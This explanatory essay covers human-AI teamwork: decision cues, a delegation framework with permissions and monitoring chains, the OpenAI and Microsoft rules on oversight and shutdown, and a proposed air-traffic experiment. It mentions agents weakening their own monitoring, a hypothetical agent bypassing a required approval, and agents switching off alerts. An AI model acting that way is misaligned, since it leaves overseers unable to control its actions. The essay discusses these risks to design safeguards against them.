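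However, cues can themselves influence decisions. In one case, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and 9 of those 12 chose to. Of the 6 doctors who had no AI, 1 considered diuretics. A difference this large in how many doctors considered them would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that naming an option may make people more likely to take it. The real patient's doctor had given no fluids and continued the blood pressure drugs, but nobody knows which choice was better.

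The doctors wanted help mainly where practice varies and no guideline applies. Several preferred what one called "true data", such as figures on identifiable groups of similar patients. Such figures are easier to check than a model's account of its own reasoning, but they can still mislead. For example, a drug given mostly to sicker patients could look harmful even if it helped them.

Sivaraman and colleagues also use cues to explain why studies of AI explanations disagree. One earlier study found that showing similar examples led to better decisions than highlighting features of the case, while another found the reverse. However, the examples in the first study came with information on whether the AI had been right, and the highlighting in the second pointed directly to the relevant part of a chest X-ray. The studies may therefore have used the same names for explanations that gave people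 different information.

The sepsis study recorded how cues influenced reasoning but didn't measure whether decisions improved. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest removing cues from the same system one at a time to see which help. The test would need to leave in some wrong or irrelevant cues, since a cue that improves decisions when it is right may make them worse when it isn't.

### A framework for handing work over

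Cues help someone who is still making the decision herself. If she delegates it to an AI agent, the agent may not recognise limits that a colleague would take for granted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework that makes these limits explicit. The framework treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility along with the task, and it applies whether each party is a person or an AI.

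Suppose a controller wants an agent to clear a backlog of flight-plan changes. Under the framework, the handover would go roughly as follows.

1. She considers how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and how easily someone could check the result.
2. She or the agent splits the job until each part produces something that a person or program can check.
3. They specify the agent's role, what it may access, how often it reports and what would make it stop.
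4. She or another system monitors the work, and takes a part away from the agent if it goes wrong.
5. Someone verifies the result before the job counts as finished.

Permissions are the most convincing part. An agent gets only the access its task requires, and in risky work it keeps that access only until the task ends. If it delegates part of the job to a second agent, it can pass on only the access that part needs. An agent that can edit flight plans but has no access to the alert settings can't turn off an alert, however it interprets the deadline. This protection would work even for agents like those that took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, unless someone had given them the access by mistake.

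Monitoring depends more on the agents. In a chain where agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no direct view of C's work. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A checks both the report and B's own work. The signature shows who made the report but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. If B and C run on the same model, B may well overlook C's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that relying on a few models can make failures spread.

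For accountability, the framework includes "liability firebreaks" in long chains of agents. At agreed points, an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. This would keep a user from becoming responsible for the work of a tenth agent she has never heard of. But software has no money or career to lose, so the rule works only if a company or person is liable for each agent. The framework would also have agents put up a deposit before starting, which can pay for a late delivery but can't settle who is responsible for a collision.

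Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a chain mainly to absorb blame. They want an agent to interrupt its user more often when a case is uncertain or serious, and seldom otherwise, because too many requests lead people to approve without thinking. The Claude Code experiment, in which people refused a dangerous command less often as requests increased, supports this advice. Following it would still require a reliable way to recognise uncertain cases, and models are often confident when they are wrong.

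The framework doesn't suit every task. Nobody can split a triage decision into parts with checkable answers when the dispute is over whom to treat first, and Tomašev and colleagues leave such value judgements to people. They also accept that small, predictable jobs aren't worth the overhead. An air traffic controller with eight minutes to separate two aircraft has no time to negotiate terms. To find out whether each safeguard is worth the overhead, researchers could give the same agents the same jobs with and without it, then count unauthorised actions, missed errors and hours spent.

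### Rules on when to follow, ask or stop

Permissions can't cover everything an agent does with the access it has. Two companies have published rules for behavior that permissions don't cover, and these rules might substitute for some of the common sense and stable priorities that people expect of a colleague.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Model Spec now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

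Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes who may instruct the model. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. Another new part of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

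Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document focused on keeping people in control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task that it can complete only by working around the rules.

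Suppose the agent clearing flight plans needs a supervisor's approval for one change, but the supervisor is away and the agent finds a way to make the change without her. Microsoft's rule clearly forbids this, even if the agent misses the deadline as a result. OpenAI's rules on oversight may well lead to the same result. The two differ more when no rule or instruction applies. If a change would delay a medical flight that the controller hasn't noticed, OpenAI's approach relies on the model to infer that the controller would want to know before the agent makes the change.

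Microsoft's draft thus leaves less to the model's judgement when finishing a job conflicts with a rule, while OpenAI gives judgement a larger role where instructions don't cover the situation. The difference is smaller in practice, because a model still has to judge whether an action counts as a workaround. If an agent interprets its instructions as allowing it to switch off an alert, it won't treat doing so as a violation.

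Examples could show a model where to draw such lines. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they teach little about hard cases. He considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. If he is right, the reorganisation around values may change models' behaviour less than the announcement suggests.

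Microsoft's rule would be easier to test than a model's judgement. Researchers could block a task, leave a forbidden workaround available and count how often the model uses it. To test judgement, they would need to know what each user would have wanted, which they could learn by asking the user before the model acts. They should count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones, because a model could avoid overstepping by asking about everything. Microsoft had not used the draft in training by September, and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

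### Borrowing from human-animal teams

The National Academies committee that studied human-AI teams suggested human-animal teams as a better comparison than all-human teams. This comparison avoids several assumptions about colleagues that don't hold for AI. A handler doesn't assume that a dog that can find people under rubble can do other difficult things and doesn't ask it for reasons, and nobody expects the dog to answer for a mistake.

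People who work with AI could adopt some habits from search-dog teams. A handler and a search dog train together and take tests as a pair. When the dog signals that it has found someone, rescuers have a reason to dig, but they don't treat the signal as proof. An air traffic centre could likewise test each controller together with the system she will use and check proposed turns with separate software.

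One objection is that comparing AI to a dog replaces one analogy with another. A dog can't write a persuasive explanation, its abilities don't change overnight with a software update, and identical copies of it don't work in every neighbouring sector. People also misread animals. In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to tiny movements by the people questioning it.

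The objection is a good reason not to treat AI as a kind of animal, but it doesn't count against the habits. Each of them is justified without the comparison to dogs, because copies of a model share errors and users differ in how well they spot the system's mistakes. The comparison would even mislead people about how often to repeat the test, since an AI can change much faster than a dog.

The committee only suggested the comparison, so its value for training has not yet been shown. To test it, researchers could teach one group of controllers to work with the system as a teammate and teach another group the handler's habits. They would then update the system and compare how many new errors each group caught.

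### What research agendas ask for

In 2022 the National Academies committee called for research on how to measure and predict the performance of human-AI teams, what AI systems should show people, how trust develops, how human and machine biases affect each other, and how to train people for this work. These questions still matter, but because the committee started from human-AI teams, its agenda is better suited to improving them than to finding out whether another arrangement would work better.

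Hughes and Habli, at the University of York, ask for a checklist for reporting what kind of team an experiment studied. Their review had found very different arrangements under the same name. The checklist might cover the features they used to classify teams, and it would help readers see whether a result applies to the kind of team they have in mind.

In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) focus on results and define synergy as a person and an AI performing better together than either does alone. Reviews of many experiments show that AI usually improves people's performance but rarely produces synergy. In the example of the 100 conflicts, where the controller gets 80 right alone and the system gets 86, a joint score of 84 would mean that the system had helped her without producing synergy.

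Turchi and colleagues think researchers have concentrated too much on explanations, trust and interfaces. They list six elements that designers should consider together:

- the social and organisational setting
- assumptions about how people make decisions
- the people involved
- the AI's capabilities
- the interaction
- a broad evaluation that includes skills, wellbeing and accountability as well as accuracy

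The list came from workshops. Its main weakness is its breadth, since almost any failure could involve one of the six elements, and so the list can't be used to predict which change would help. Its most useful requirement is that evaluations measure more than accuracy. An arrangement that produces 92 correct turns today may still be a poor choice if controllers gradually lose the skill to take over when the system fails.

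### An experiment with three interfaces

None of the studies behind these proposals compares a colleague-based interface with an alternative while keeping the AI and the task the same. An experiment in air traffic control could do this with three interfaces:

- **Colleague.** The system has a name, talks in the first person, recommends one turn and gives its reasons.
- **Plain recommendation.** The screen shows the same turn and the same reasons, with no name or conversation.
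- **Cues.** The screen shows the proposed turn beside two others, with the resulting distances and nearby traffic calculated by separate software. It doesn't mark any of the three as recommended.

The plain recommendation is necessary because the colleague and the cues differ in both manner and content. If controllers did equally well with the plain recommendation and the colleague, but better with the cues, the benefit would come from the content. If they did better with the plain recommendation than with the colleague, the social manner would be harming their performance.

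Forty-two qualified controllers would each use all three interfaces on different days, with seven controllers for each of the six possible orders. Each day would have 100 simulated conflicts, 60 simple and 40 complex. The system would propose an unsafe turn in 12 of the simple conflicts and 2 of the complex ones, so that its performance was jagged. The errors in simple conflicts would affect a different kind each day, such as aircraft at different speeds or near the edge of the sector, so that controllers could not use what they learned on one day to find the errors on the next. Each controller would also solve 100 similar conflicts without AI.

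The main measure would be the share of unsafe turns that controllers let through. Researchers would record rejected safe turns separately, since a controller who rejected every turn would catch all the unsafe ones. With 14 unsafe turns per controller per day, the experiment should be able to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between interfaces. It could also test for synergy by comparing the joint results with those of the controllers alone and the system alone.

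At the end of each day, controllers would be given 20 new conflicts and choose which to hand over to the system before seeing its solutions. This would test delegation as well as adoption. Finally, controllers would say which interface they preferred. If most preferred the colleague interface but let through more unsafe turns with it, a centre would have good reason to overrule their preference.
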